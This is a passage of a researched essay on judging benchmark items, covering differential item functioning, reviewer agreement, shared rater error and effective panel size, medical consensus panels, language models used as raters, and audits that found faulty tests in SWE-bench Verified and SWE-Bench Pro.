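1. Sort all 360 people into bands by total score.
2. Count the right and wrong answers from each region within each band.
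3. Divide right answers by wrong ones to get each region's odds of a correct answer.
4. Divide region A's odds by region B's to get the odds ratio, which is 1 if people with similar totals do equally well.

| Total score | Region A, right / wrong | Region B, right / wrong | Odds in A | Odds in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 / 15 | 30 / 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Middle | 40 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
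| High | 72 / 18 | 20 / 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Real odds ratios vary from band to band, so the procedure combines them into one:

$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum A_r B_w / N}{\sum A_w B_r / N} = \frac{7.5 + 10 + 6}{3.75 + 5 + 3} = 2$$

*A<sub>r</sub>* and *A<sub>w</sub>* are the right and wrong answers from region A in a band, *B<sub>r</sub>* and *B<sub>w</sub>* those from region B, and *N* is the number of people in the band (120 in each here). ETS converts the result to a scale on which 0 means no difference:

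$$\Delta_{MH} = -2.35 \ln \alpha_{MH} = -1.63$$

The minus sign means that the item favours region A. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible, those from 1 to 1.5 as moderate and those above 1.5 as large. The dinner item therefore has large DIF, and chance alone would produce a difference this big less than 1% of the time.

Matching is necessary because region A has more high scorers. Overall, 71% of people from region A and 44% from region B answered the dinner item correctly, but ability accounts for part of that gap. If people from both regions answered another item correctly 20% of the time in the low band, 50% in the middle and 80% in the high band, region A would still get 60% right overall and region B only 40%, even though people of equal ability did equally well in both regions.

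The same thing happens with real data. Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, written with the AI coding tool Claude Code, analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one item the men were nearly 8 percentage points ahead, but after matching, the difference was negligible and not statistically significant. On another the women were only 3 points ahead, yet the matched comparison showed moderate DIF in their favour. Overall, 28 items had negligible DIF and three had moderate DIF, two of which favoured men.

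The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss an item that favours one group among weak test takers and the other among strong ones, because the two effects cancel out. Logistic regression predicts the chance of a correct answer from the total score and the group, and it can find such items if the analyst lets the effect of the group change with the score.

An item can also show DIF without being biased. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of region A's manners, people from region B should find the dinner item harder and the DIF is harmless, but the item is faulty if the test is meant to measure social skill in general. Briggs therefore describes a second stage, in which people who know the content try to explain the difference.

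*Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the test maker ACT, warns that when an analysis flags only about 5% of items for differential item functioning (DIF), many of the flags may be false alarms. Stricter limits for flagging would reduce false alarms but also miss more real cases. The report supports keeping items with slight or moderate DIF when reviewers find nothing in the content that would cause bias.

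### Whether reviewers find the same items

Reviewers may not pick out the same items as DIF analysis, so their judgments are not a reliable substitute for it. In *A Comparison of a Statistical and Subjective Procedure to Ascertain Item Validity*, Plake (1980) compared the items that reviewers thought were biased on an elementary school achievement test with those that a statistical procedure selected from test takers' answers. The two selections had little in common, and Plake advised test makers to seek statistical support for reviewers' choices. Engelhard, Hansche and Rutledge also found little agreement in a 1990 study of teacher certification tests.

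The results of a later study look much more favourable to reviewers. In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* (Engelhard, Davis and Hansche, 1999), 39 working members of a review committee were trained and then checked 75 items for eight cultural flaws, such as unfairly favouring males or females, and eight technical ones, such as factual errors. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they were better at spotting cultural flaws than technical ones.

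But accuracy here meant matching a classification that the researchers had made in advance by reading the items carefully, without data from test takers. The percentages also depend on how common each flaw was. If 10 of the 75 items had a particular flaw, a reviewer who never reported it would be right about the other 65 and score 87%.

The results are compatible because trained reviewers can recognise a flaw that is visible in the text but are poor at predicting which items will be harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Teachers in Impara and Plake's study had similar difficulty predicting how their own pupils would do.

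Golubovich, Grand and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development*, found only modest agreement among expert reviewers about which items were insensitive. The reviewers didn't always receive training or adequate guidance. The insensitive content they met was mostly subtle, which may partly explain the disagreement.

In two earlier studies, reported in *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013) asked students to review items. They used signal detection analysis to separate reviewers' ability to tell insensitive items from acceptable ones from their general tendency to object. Reviewers' demographic characteristics made a small difference to both, but other individual differences better predicted the quality of their reviews. Recruiting reviewers from every affected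 group may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice more insensitive items.

The second study tested how the insensitive items affected test takers. The researchers had expected the items to show DIF between men and women and to provoke negative reactions, but they found neither.

Reviewers have a more manageable task when the statistical analysis comes first, because they only have to explain differences that have already been found, rather than predict them. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning*, compared English-speaking and French-speaking pupils on two translated grade 6 tests, one in mathematics and one in social studies. They flagged items with three statistical methods, then examined the items' content to interpret the differences.

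### What test takers' answers can't reveal

Fairness reviews can be useful even when they agree poorly with DIF results, because the two methods detect partly different problems. An item can insult a group without changing anyone's score. ETS counts treating test takers with respect as part of fairness, and a test maker could reasonably drop an insulting item for that reason alone. The findings of Grand and colleagues are evidence against the stronger claim that insensitive items usually harm performance or provoke resentment. They don't rule out these effects for more offensive items, or for other groups, since the DIF analysis compared only men and women.

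Hambleton and Rodgers suggest that an offensive item may put people off the test and lower their performance without being more difficult itself. This is harder to test. If someone feels insulted by the third item and stops trying, they will lose marks across the rest of the test, and DIF analysis may not connect those losses with that item.

Bias that affects every item equally is completely invisible to a DIF analysis that matches people on the test's own total. A simple model of test answers shows why:

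$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

*P* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* the person's ability and *b* the item's difficulty. Suppose that every item assumes the manners of region A, and that this makes each one harder for people from region B by the same amount, *δ*. For them, the right-hand side becomes *θ* − (*b* + *δ*), which equals (*θ* − *δ*) − *b*. They therefore answer exactly as they would if the items were fair and their ability were lower by *δ*. The analyst would match them with less able people from region A and find no DIF.

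If the bias affects only half the items, the total scores of people from region B are still too low. If the analyst matches them with other people on those totals, they will do worse than expected on the biased items and better than expected on the fair ones. The fair items will then appear to favour them, and the analyst might remove those items by mistake. Matching people on a measure of ability from outside the test would help, provided that the measure doesn't share the bias.

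Benchmarks written by one team in one country are especially prone to this kind of bias. A reader from region B might notice it after a few pages, which gives fairness reviews an advantage, but only if the panel includes such a reader and someone asks about the test as a whole.

### Political slant depends on who is asked

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in most of the models, but Republicans perceived a stronger one.

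These people judged models' answers, not test items, but a neutrality rating also depends on how much slant the rater sees. Suppose Democrats would give an item on rent control an average of 4.5 for neutrality, and Republicans would give it 3.0. A panel of eight Democrats and two Republicans would give it an average of 4.2, above the 3.5 that NICE requires, but if the panel had two Democrats and eight Republicans, the average would be 3.3 and the item would fail.

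Benchmark makers could avoid this by reporting an average for each side and requiring both to reach the threshold. Either side could then veto an item, which may be too strict for items about facts. A correct statement about crime or the climate can look slanted to people who believe otherwise, and removing it would make the benchmark less accurate without making it fairer. Perceived slant is a good reason to recheck an item, but the makers still have to check whether the answer key is right.

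### Labelling what an item requires

Researchers can ask raters what knowledge an item requires, rather than how neutral it is. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Global MMLU*, a version of the knowledge benchmark MMLU in 42 languages. People labelled a sample of 2,850 questions by whether they required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. About 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

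The labels let users calculate results with and without the culturally sensitive questions, and the models' ranking changed depending on which questions were included. A neutrality rating of 4.5 doesn't allow this comparison. Labels are also easier to check, because a critic can point to the custom or place that a question depends on.

They still require judgement, and the labellers' culture can mislead them. People rarely notice knowledge that everyone around them shares. Someone who has always waited for the host to sit may label the dinner item as requiring no cultural knowledge.

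Labels would suit NICE, since Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some of its norms may not hold in other cultures. If they labelled the items that depend on a Chinese custom, users elsewhere could set those items aside or have local people check the answer keys. The labels would describe the construct in the sociocultural dimension, but would point to possible faults in a dimension such as emotional utilization.

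### DIF when the test takers are models

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of a benchmark requires groups of models to compare. An analyst might group models by their developer's country, release date or whether their weights are public. None of these groupings matches a human group very closely. For example, a Chinese company's model is trained on a great deal of English text, and models from different countries may be trained on many of the same web pages.

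In the NICE results, the two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-pro and Qwen3.6-plus, averaged 64% on the sociocultural items, where one might expect them to have an advantage. The three American models averaged 69%. Over the whole benchmark, the gap was smaller, at 74% against 76%. These scores give no sign that the items favour Chinese models, but five models and 12 items provide very weak evidence either way.

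The main obstacle is having too few test takers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, an analyst needs roughly 140 test takers in each group, even before allowing for the matching. The analysis of MMLU-Pro by Jiang and colleagues had 72 models. If these were split into two groups of 36, an item with a true odds ratio of 2 would reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time.

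Even 72 overstates the number of independent models, since models from one developer often share training data and methods and tend to make the same mistakes. Running a model several times adds almost nothing, because repeated runs are much closer to one person taking a test several times than to several people taking it. Qi and colleagues nonetheless list three runs of each of five models as 15 language models in one table.

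DIF may have a cause other than bias. If models released after the benchmark answer an item correctly more often than older models with similar total scores, the newer models may have seen the answer during training. Jiang and colleagues note that testing organisations watch for shifts in item statistics over time partly because such shifts can reveal leaks. Looking for leaks this way is a useful application of DIF, but it doesn't test neutrality. DIF analysis requires every model's answer to every item, which most benchmark makers don't publish. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection of such data, OpenEval.

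For a benchmark of social judgement, testing people would be more informative. DIF between models mainly reflects how developers trained them, whereas DIF between groups of people bears directly on whether the answer key favours one group's manners or values. The human comparison group for NICE can't supply this evidence, because all 14 members were educated native Chinese speakers. If they were split into two groups of seven, one person's answer to an item would change a group's result by 14 percentage points. A few hundred people from several regions and generations, ranking the responses without seeing the key, would be enough to detect the larger differences.

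## Panels whose members share a background

If every rater comes from region A, where guests wait for the host to sit, none of them may notice that the dinner item depends on a local custom. They would all rate it too generously, and their scores would still be close together. A simple model separates this kind of mistake from ordinary differences of opinion:

$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is rater *j*'s score for item *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the item's quality, the score it deserves for the benchmark's stated purpose. The shared error, *s<sub>i</sub>*, is the same for every rater on the panel, and the individual error, *e<sub>ij</sub>*, differs from rater to rater.

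Suppose the panel gives the dinner item five 5s, four 4s and one 3, for a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation (SD) across raters of 0.70. The scores would be the same whether the item deserved a 4.4, or deserved a 3.0 and the raters had a shared error that added 1.4 points to every score. Quality and shared error are constant across the panel, so the spread of the scores comes only from individual error. No agreement statistic calculated from those ten scores can distinguish the two cases.

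Statistics that use many items don't solve the problem. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can even rise when raters share errors, because they then order the items more consistently. Suppose the items' quality has a variance of 0.1 and individual errors have a variance of 0.8. The single-rater ICC is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the raters also share errors that vary from item to item, with a variance of 0.3 and no relation to quality, the ICC rises to 0.4/1.2, or 0.33.

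### The effective number of raters

Averaging reduces individual error but leaves shared error untouched. If each rater's total error has variance *σ*² and any two raters' errors correlate at *ρ*, the error of the panel's average has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

A panel of independent raters would have an error variance of *σ*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters who would be as accurate as the actual panel:

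$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ten raters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or 1.8.

| Correlation between raters' errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A panel whose raters' errors correlate at *ρ* can never be worth more than 1/*ρ* independent raters, so at a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, however large the panel. If an item deserves a 3.0, the cutoff is 3.5, and each rater's error has an SD of one point, then under a normal approximation ten independent raters would wrongly pass the item about 6% of the time. Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 would pass it 25% of the time, and 100 such raters 24% of the time.

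The formula simplifies by assuming that every pair of raters is equally correlated. More seriously, benchmark makers can't estimate *ρ* from ratings alone. They would need to know the true quality of at least some items, or compare the panel with people who are unlikely to share its errors.

### Who rated NICE

Qi and colleagues required every rater to have graduate training in psychology (including social cognition and psychometrics), sociology, AI, human-computer interaction or a related field. Raters also needed at least three years' experience as researchers or practitioners in such a field and had to have used at least three mainstream AI tools. The two internal raters came from computer science and AI, and the 10 external raters had expertise in psychology and human–AI interaction.

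These requirements are sensible for judging whether an item fits a psychological construct, but they barely address age, region, class or religion, which probably matter more for judging manners. Qi and colleagues say they chose the framework's experts for their discipline, methods and expertise rather than their demographic characteristics, and that they used similar criteria for the item raters. They don't report the raters' ages or home regions, so readers can't tell how varied the panel was in either respect.

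The two item writers had to meet the same requirements as the raters. This is a weakness because a panel is most useful for catching mistakes the writers can't see themselves. If writers and raters have learned the same theories of emotion, an item that depends on a doubtful theory may look correct to all of them.

The effect could be large compared with the published spread. For the validity of a typical communication item, the SD across raters is about 0.92, so the mean of ten ratings has a standard error of 0.29. If half of the raters' error variance were shared, the true standard error would be about 0.96. The NICE data do not show whether the shared part is a half, a tenth or almost nothing.

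The requirement to have used AI tools could matter for items about how an AI system should behave. NICE's social responsibility dimension includes whether the system explains its reasoning and protects private information, trade secrets and state secrets. Self-consistency includes whether it keeps a stable personality and style. The five models outscored the human comparison group by the widest margins on these two dimensions, 90% to 73% and 72% to 58%. One possible reason is that the answer keys reflect conventions familiar to people who work with AI but not to others. But the models led by nearly as much on emotional utilization, which has no such connection with AI, so they may simply be better at these items. Asking people who rarely use AI to rank the responses and explain their choices would help settle the question.

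### When a shared background is appropriate

A panel's shared view counts as an error only if it differs from the standard the benchmark is supposed to apply. If a benchmark tests knowledge of Chinese table manners, people who grew up with those manners are the right raters, and adding foreigners would mostly make the panel less informed. The same ratings would be weaker evidence for a benchmark of social intelligence in general. Qi and colleagues ask readers to interpret their results within a Chinese cultural setting, which makes the panel a better match for the claim.

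A narrow panel can also be justified when the subject is technical. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes a Dutch panel on treatments for an enlarged prostate that was made up entirely of urologists. It left out general practitioners because in the Netherlands they don't choose between the more and less invasive treatments. A Spanish panel on heart procedures left out internists for the same reason, while an American one included two.

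These choices are meant to include the kinds of people who make the decision in practice. Even when panellists share a profession, Fitch and colleagues look for variety within it. The Dutch urologists, for example, came from both university hospitals and general clinics. The manual recommends choosing panellists from different regions and workplaces, avoiding conflicts of interest, and seeking nominations from several sources. It also warns against choosing people because they are easy to reach, which may tempt a benchmark team that has qualified colleagues nearby.

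The manual also advises against choosing people with rigid views on the subject. This may improve the meeting, but it could exclude the person most willing to disagree with the rest of the panel. Benchmark makers have less reason to follow this advice, since their raters can work alone and in writing.

A shared background can cause errors even in a technical field. For example, ten engineers who learned an outdated safety limit from the same textbook could all approve a wrong answer key.

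### Different panels, different ratings

The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given the same material to panels with different members. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that met at RAND in 1990 and 1991. One had only chiropractors, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. Panelists rated whether spinal manipulation was appropriate for many types of patient with low back pain, first alone and then at a meeting. Both panels rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractic panel was more likely than the mixed panel to rate it appropriate.

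Shekelle (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Chiropractic Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back-Pain*, then applied the two panels' ratings to real treatment. Eight chiropractors took part, with ten patient records chosen at random from each practice.

| Verdict on the same cases | By the mixed panel's ratings | By the all-chiropractic panel's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 38% | 74% |
| Inappropriate | 26% | 7% |
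| Neither (the remainder) | 36% | 19% |

The panels' verdicts agreed on only 48% of the cases. (The abstract's conclusion puts inappropriate care at between 7% and 19%, but its results give 26% as the higher figure.)

The mixed panel had disagreed relatively little. In Dynamic Chiropractic's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*, the text of a talk, the project's leader Paul Shekelle lists its members as three chiropractors, two orthopaedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family doctor trained in manipulation. After their discussion, they disagreed on only 12% of the 1,550 types of patient, the second-lowest level on any RAND panel up to then. A panel of heart specialists and surgeons had recently disagreed on 18%. Anyone who saw only the mixed panel's results could reasonably have thought the matter was fairly settled, and would have had no reason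 to expect such different verdicts on actual patients from nine chiropractors.

These numbers don't show which panel was right. Chiropractors know more about manipulation, but they also earn a living from it, and either could explain their higher ratings. Coulter's conclusion that people who use a procedure are more likely to rate it as appropriate fits both explanations. In the model, the difference between two panels' averages estimates the difference between their shared errors, but not the size of either error.

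Chance must also account for some of the difference, because even two panels with the same kinds of members would not agree perfectly. For *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) assembled three mixed panels of nine for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and operations to restore blood flow to the heart. They drew each panel by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialist societies, which kept the panels alike in composition.

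The panels agreed on whether surgery was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of the heart scenarios and 70% to 88% of the hysterectomy scenarios, but kappa was only 0.52 for heart surgery and 0.51 for hysterectomy. When the researchers applied the ratings to real patients, the share of inappropriate operations varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means the highest figure was double the lowest. In the chiropractic study, the mixed panel's figure for inappropriate care was nearly four times the other panel's. The comparison is rough because the procedures differ, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large in the expected direction.

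A panel's composition also affects ratings of quality measures, which resemble test items more closely than treatments do. *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings* (Campbell, 1999) reports a postal survey in which British health managers and family doctors judged the face validity of 240 possible indicators of good primary care. Managers gave significantly higher ratings, so a panel of managers would have kept more indicators at the same cutoff. Perhaps managers found the measures useful while doctors expected more paperwork, or perhaps doctors knew better how a measure could mislead. The type of feedback between rounds also affected the later ratings.

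### The reward for choosing similar raters

Schifano and Niederberger, citing earlier research, note that mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer points than panels of similar people. They add that researchers regard varied professional knowledge as a sign of quality in a panel. A benchmark maker who recruits a wider range of raters may therefore improve the ratings but publish worse agreement figures, and ranking benchmarks by their CV would favour the narrower panel.

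Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues (2011), in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, reviewed 80 studies that selected measures of healthcare quality. Of the 69 studies that reported their panels' specialties, 23% used panels whose members all came from one specialty. The most common stated reason for choosing an expert was renown, followed by membership of an organisation. Only 9% of the studies reported how many years of experience the experts had. Patients sat on eight of the 40 panels that included several kinds of stakeholder.

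Panels that check test questions may be even less varied because they are often very small. *Utility of RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in validating multiple-choice questions on ECG* describes a panel of nine experts for exam questions on heart tracings. The researchers note that most earlier panels for medical exam questions had fewer than five experts and that this could reduce diversity.

A larger panel isn't necessarily more varied. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, drew random subsamples from three surveys with 175, 333 and 553 participants. In subsamples of 60 people, an average of 81% of the items had the same median as in the full survey. Increasing the subsample from 80 to 160 people raised that average by only about three percentage points. These results help in deciding how many people to recruit from a given population,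 but the full survey is taken as correct, so if all 553 participants in the largest survey shared an error, a subsample that reproduced it would count as a success.

### Three psychiatrists who did not agree

Sharing a profession doesn't guarantee that experts will rate alike. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by language models to invented messages about mental health. Four models each answered 90 messages, which varied in the severity of the problem and how directly the person described it. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated scoring guide to judge eight aspects of safety and quality.

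Their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. On one aspect, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means ratings of the same response differed more than randomly chosen ratings would. Disagreement was greatest on responses about suicide and self-harm and smallest on those about ADHD.

Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. An ICC can be low because the responses are similar in quality, but that can't explain these consistent differences. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues therefore see the differences as principled disagreement rather than measurement error. They argue that averaging such scores blends different clinical philosophies into a compromise that none of the experts holds.

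The study shows that a job title poorly predicts how someone will judge a response, though three raters are too few to show how common these outlooks are among psychiatrists. A benchmark maker who wants different perspectives could ask candidates to explain their ratings of a few trial items, then choose people who reason differently.

The psychiatrists could also have shared an error despite disagreeing. For example, they could differ about how directive a response should be while all overestimating how well anyone can judge suicide risk from a short text. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Even if the three had agreed closely on those responses, their agreement would not have been strong evidence that they were right.

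### Language models as extra raters

Song and colleagues added ChatGPT to their panel of four human experts for the FALCON-AI scale. They showed the human experts the items for the first time during video interviews, partly to stop them from using AI to prepare their feedback. They gave ChatGPT the same document and told it to act as an expert in AI in education with university teaching experience.

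Song and colleagues measured agreement as the share of ratings that matched the most common rating for an item.

| Criterion | Agreement among the four humans | Agreement with ChatGPT added | Humans' average ratings (out of 3) | ChatGPT's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.77 | 0.79 | 2.26 to 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Relevance | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.55 to 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Necessity | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.52 to 2.86 | 2.65 |

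The small rises for clarity and relevance are weak evidence that ChatGPT rated well. Its average of 2.91 for clarity means it gave the top score to at least 39 of the 43 items. A program that gave every item a 3, whatever its content, would probably have raised the agreement figure too, because 3 was evidently the humans' usual score. The fall for necessity could be more informative, since ChatGPT may have given lower scores to superfluous items that the humans rated highly. Those lower scores may equally have been wrong about what university teachers need to know.

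A model adds more to a panel of human raters when its errors are less correlated with theirs. Four humans whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent raters. Adding a model whose errors also correlate with theirs at 0.5 raises this to only 1.7, while adding an equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.3. Higher agreement after adding a model is therefore not evidence that the model has contributed much.

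Using several models instead of one may help less than using the same number of independent raters. In the NICE results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which come from different companies, both got every nonverbal communication item wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus got them all right. There were only a few such items, so this is weak evidence of how often models' errors coincide in general. But it shows that a panel of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could have agreed perfectly on the wrong rankings, assuming the answer key is correct. Ten runs of a single model would be even worse. If their errors correlated at 0.9, they would be equivalent to 1.1 independent raters.

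When a benchmark is meant to test language models, a model on the rating panel may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. GPT-5.5 ranked the 180-degree bow second, so as a panelist it might have given the item a low rating for a faulty key. Makers who acted on that rating would have removed an item that exposes a weakness in language models. Models are safer as a source of comments, such as lists of possible misreadings, which the makers can check.

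### Ways to look for shared error

Benchmark makers can reduce shared error without adding raters by recruiting from more backgrounds. The table assumes ten equally accurate raters, with errors that correlate at 0.5 between raters of the same background.

| Make-up of the panel | Effective number if errors are unrelated across backgrounds | Effective number if they correlate at 0.2 across backgrounds |
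|---|---|---|
| Ten people of one background | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Five from each of two backgrounds | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Two from each of five backgrounds | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| One from each of ten backgrounds | 10 | 3.6 |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, because all the raters read the same text and know that a team of researchers considers it a good item. Even in that column, including raters from a second background helps more than adding 90 raters from the first. The benefit will be smaller if the new raters know too little to judge the items well.

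A mixed panel's overall mean can hide one group's objection, as in the example of Democrats and Republicans rating an item on rent control, so benchmark makers should at least publish the group means. The groups need not be equal in size, but two people are too few to represent a group. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse groups separately when each has 15 to 20 members. In the resampling by Manyara and colleagues, samples of 20 to 30 from a single group reproduced 64% to 77% of the medians.

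Using two separate panels makes the comparison cleaner, because members of one can't influence the other, but the results for single items are imprecise. With ten raters on each panel and an SD across raters of 0.9, the difference between the panels' averages has a standard error of 0.4, so only gaps of about 0.8 points or more can be distinguished from chance. The makers could investigate the items with the largest gaps, though a few of those gaps will be accidental. Close agreement between the panels is evidence only against errors that they don't share, and two panels from different universities in the same city may have nearly everything relevant in common.

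Outsiders can do a different job from the experts. Someone without training in psychology can't easily say whether an item measures social perception or social understanding, but can rank the responses without seeing the key and explain the ranking. For NICE, useful outsiders would include older people, people from other regions, and those who rarely use AI. The makers could also recruit people who might use the AI systems being tested. About a quarter of the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed similarly included patients or others affected by the decision. Outsiders will sometimes object because they don't know something that the item legitimately tests, so an objection should lead the makers to check the item but shouldn't by itself count against it.

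The most direct test is to plant faulty items, because the makers know what is wrong with them. They could hide ten among the real items, five with a wrong answer key and five that depend on a custom from another region. If the panel catches all the wrong keys but none of the items that depend on a custom, it has a blind spot that its agreement statistics would not show. Ten items give only a rough estimate, since a panel that catches nine could have a true detection rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

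The makers can plant only faults they can think of, and a team that shares the raters' background will probably overlook the same faults as the raters. People from outside the team should write some of the planted items. In the dinner example, someone from region B could write an item whose key depends on a custom from region A, and the makers could see whether any rater from region A objects.

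## Rated items in use: what errors later turned up

Once a benchmark is in use, real faults in its items can test the panel that rated them, much as deliberately planted faults would. Few benchmark makers plant such faults. Good models keep failing the same items, and eventually someone investigates. Auditors have re-examined two prominent benchmarks that experts had screened item by item, and found many faulty items in both.

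### How developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks based on real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that the project's developers wrote to accompany their own fix. These tests can wrongly reject a fix that works.

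OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three raters per task. OpenAI's engineers had labelled 50 tasks and used them to test prospective raters. The rating form, which OpenAI published as *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, has two main questions.

| Score | Is the problem description clear enough? | Do the tests accept all reasonable solutions? |
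|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the requirements are clear | Yes, every possible solution |
| 1 | It has gaps, but one sensible reading | Most, but they may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague about what would count as success | They may reject perfectly reasonable ones |
| 3 | It is nearly impossible to understand | They are too narrow or broad, or test something else |

Raters had to explain both scores in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the task would take, reported any other major problem and rated their own confidence.

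For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores rather than their average. It dropped a task if that score was 2 or 3 on either question, or if anyone had reported another major problem. Scores of 0, 0 and 2, which average 0.67, were therefore enough to exclude a task.

The table shows what such a rule gains and costs if each rater notices a faulty task 60% of the time, wrongly condemns a sound one 10% of the time, and works independently. (The percentages are invented.)

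| Objections needed to drop a task | Faulty tasks dropped | Sound tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 94% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 22% | 0.1% |

OpenAI accepted that its rule would remove some sound tasks, which it could afford because it had so many.

Raters flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% of the tasks failed for these or other problems. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

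Test results suggest that the ratings were informative. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the screened one. The screened set had fewer long tasks, but models also did better on it among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. If all the tasks that passed screening were like the 500 in the screened set, GPT-4o solved only about 8% of the tasks that the raters rejected.

### The faults that three raters missed

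OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 surviving tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

Serious faults turned up in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details of the official fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

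One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. The 2024 form had warned raters about tests that rely on a new function name from the official fix. Since the task was kept, none of its three raters can have scored its tests above 1.

The form's instructions may have contributed to the mistake, because they were to study the official fix before reading the description. Someone who has just seen `get_annotation` in the solution may not notice that the description doesn't mention it. If raters had first attempted the task without seeing the solution, they would probably have chosen a different name and discovered the problem.

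The 82 tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, but the raters may have caught most of the faulty tasks in the original set. If faults were equally common among all 540 tasks that passed the screening, about 88 faulty tasks got through. The raters removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were faulty, the raters caught 93% of the faulty tasks, and if only half were, 87%. Many faults remained mainly because the original set had so many. Both percentages could be too high, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't reject every correct solution, but they could accept wrong ones.

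The faults also limited what scores could show. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and gave roughly the right software release for it. The model had evidently learned about the change during training. Tests that require an unstated name therefore favour models that remember the answer over models that work from the description.

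OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

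The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Faulty items can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an audit that starts from models' failures will tend to miss the ones that raise it.

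### Humanity's Last Exam and the search for hard questions

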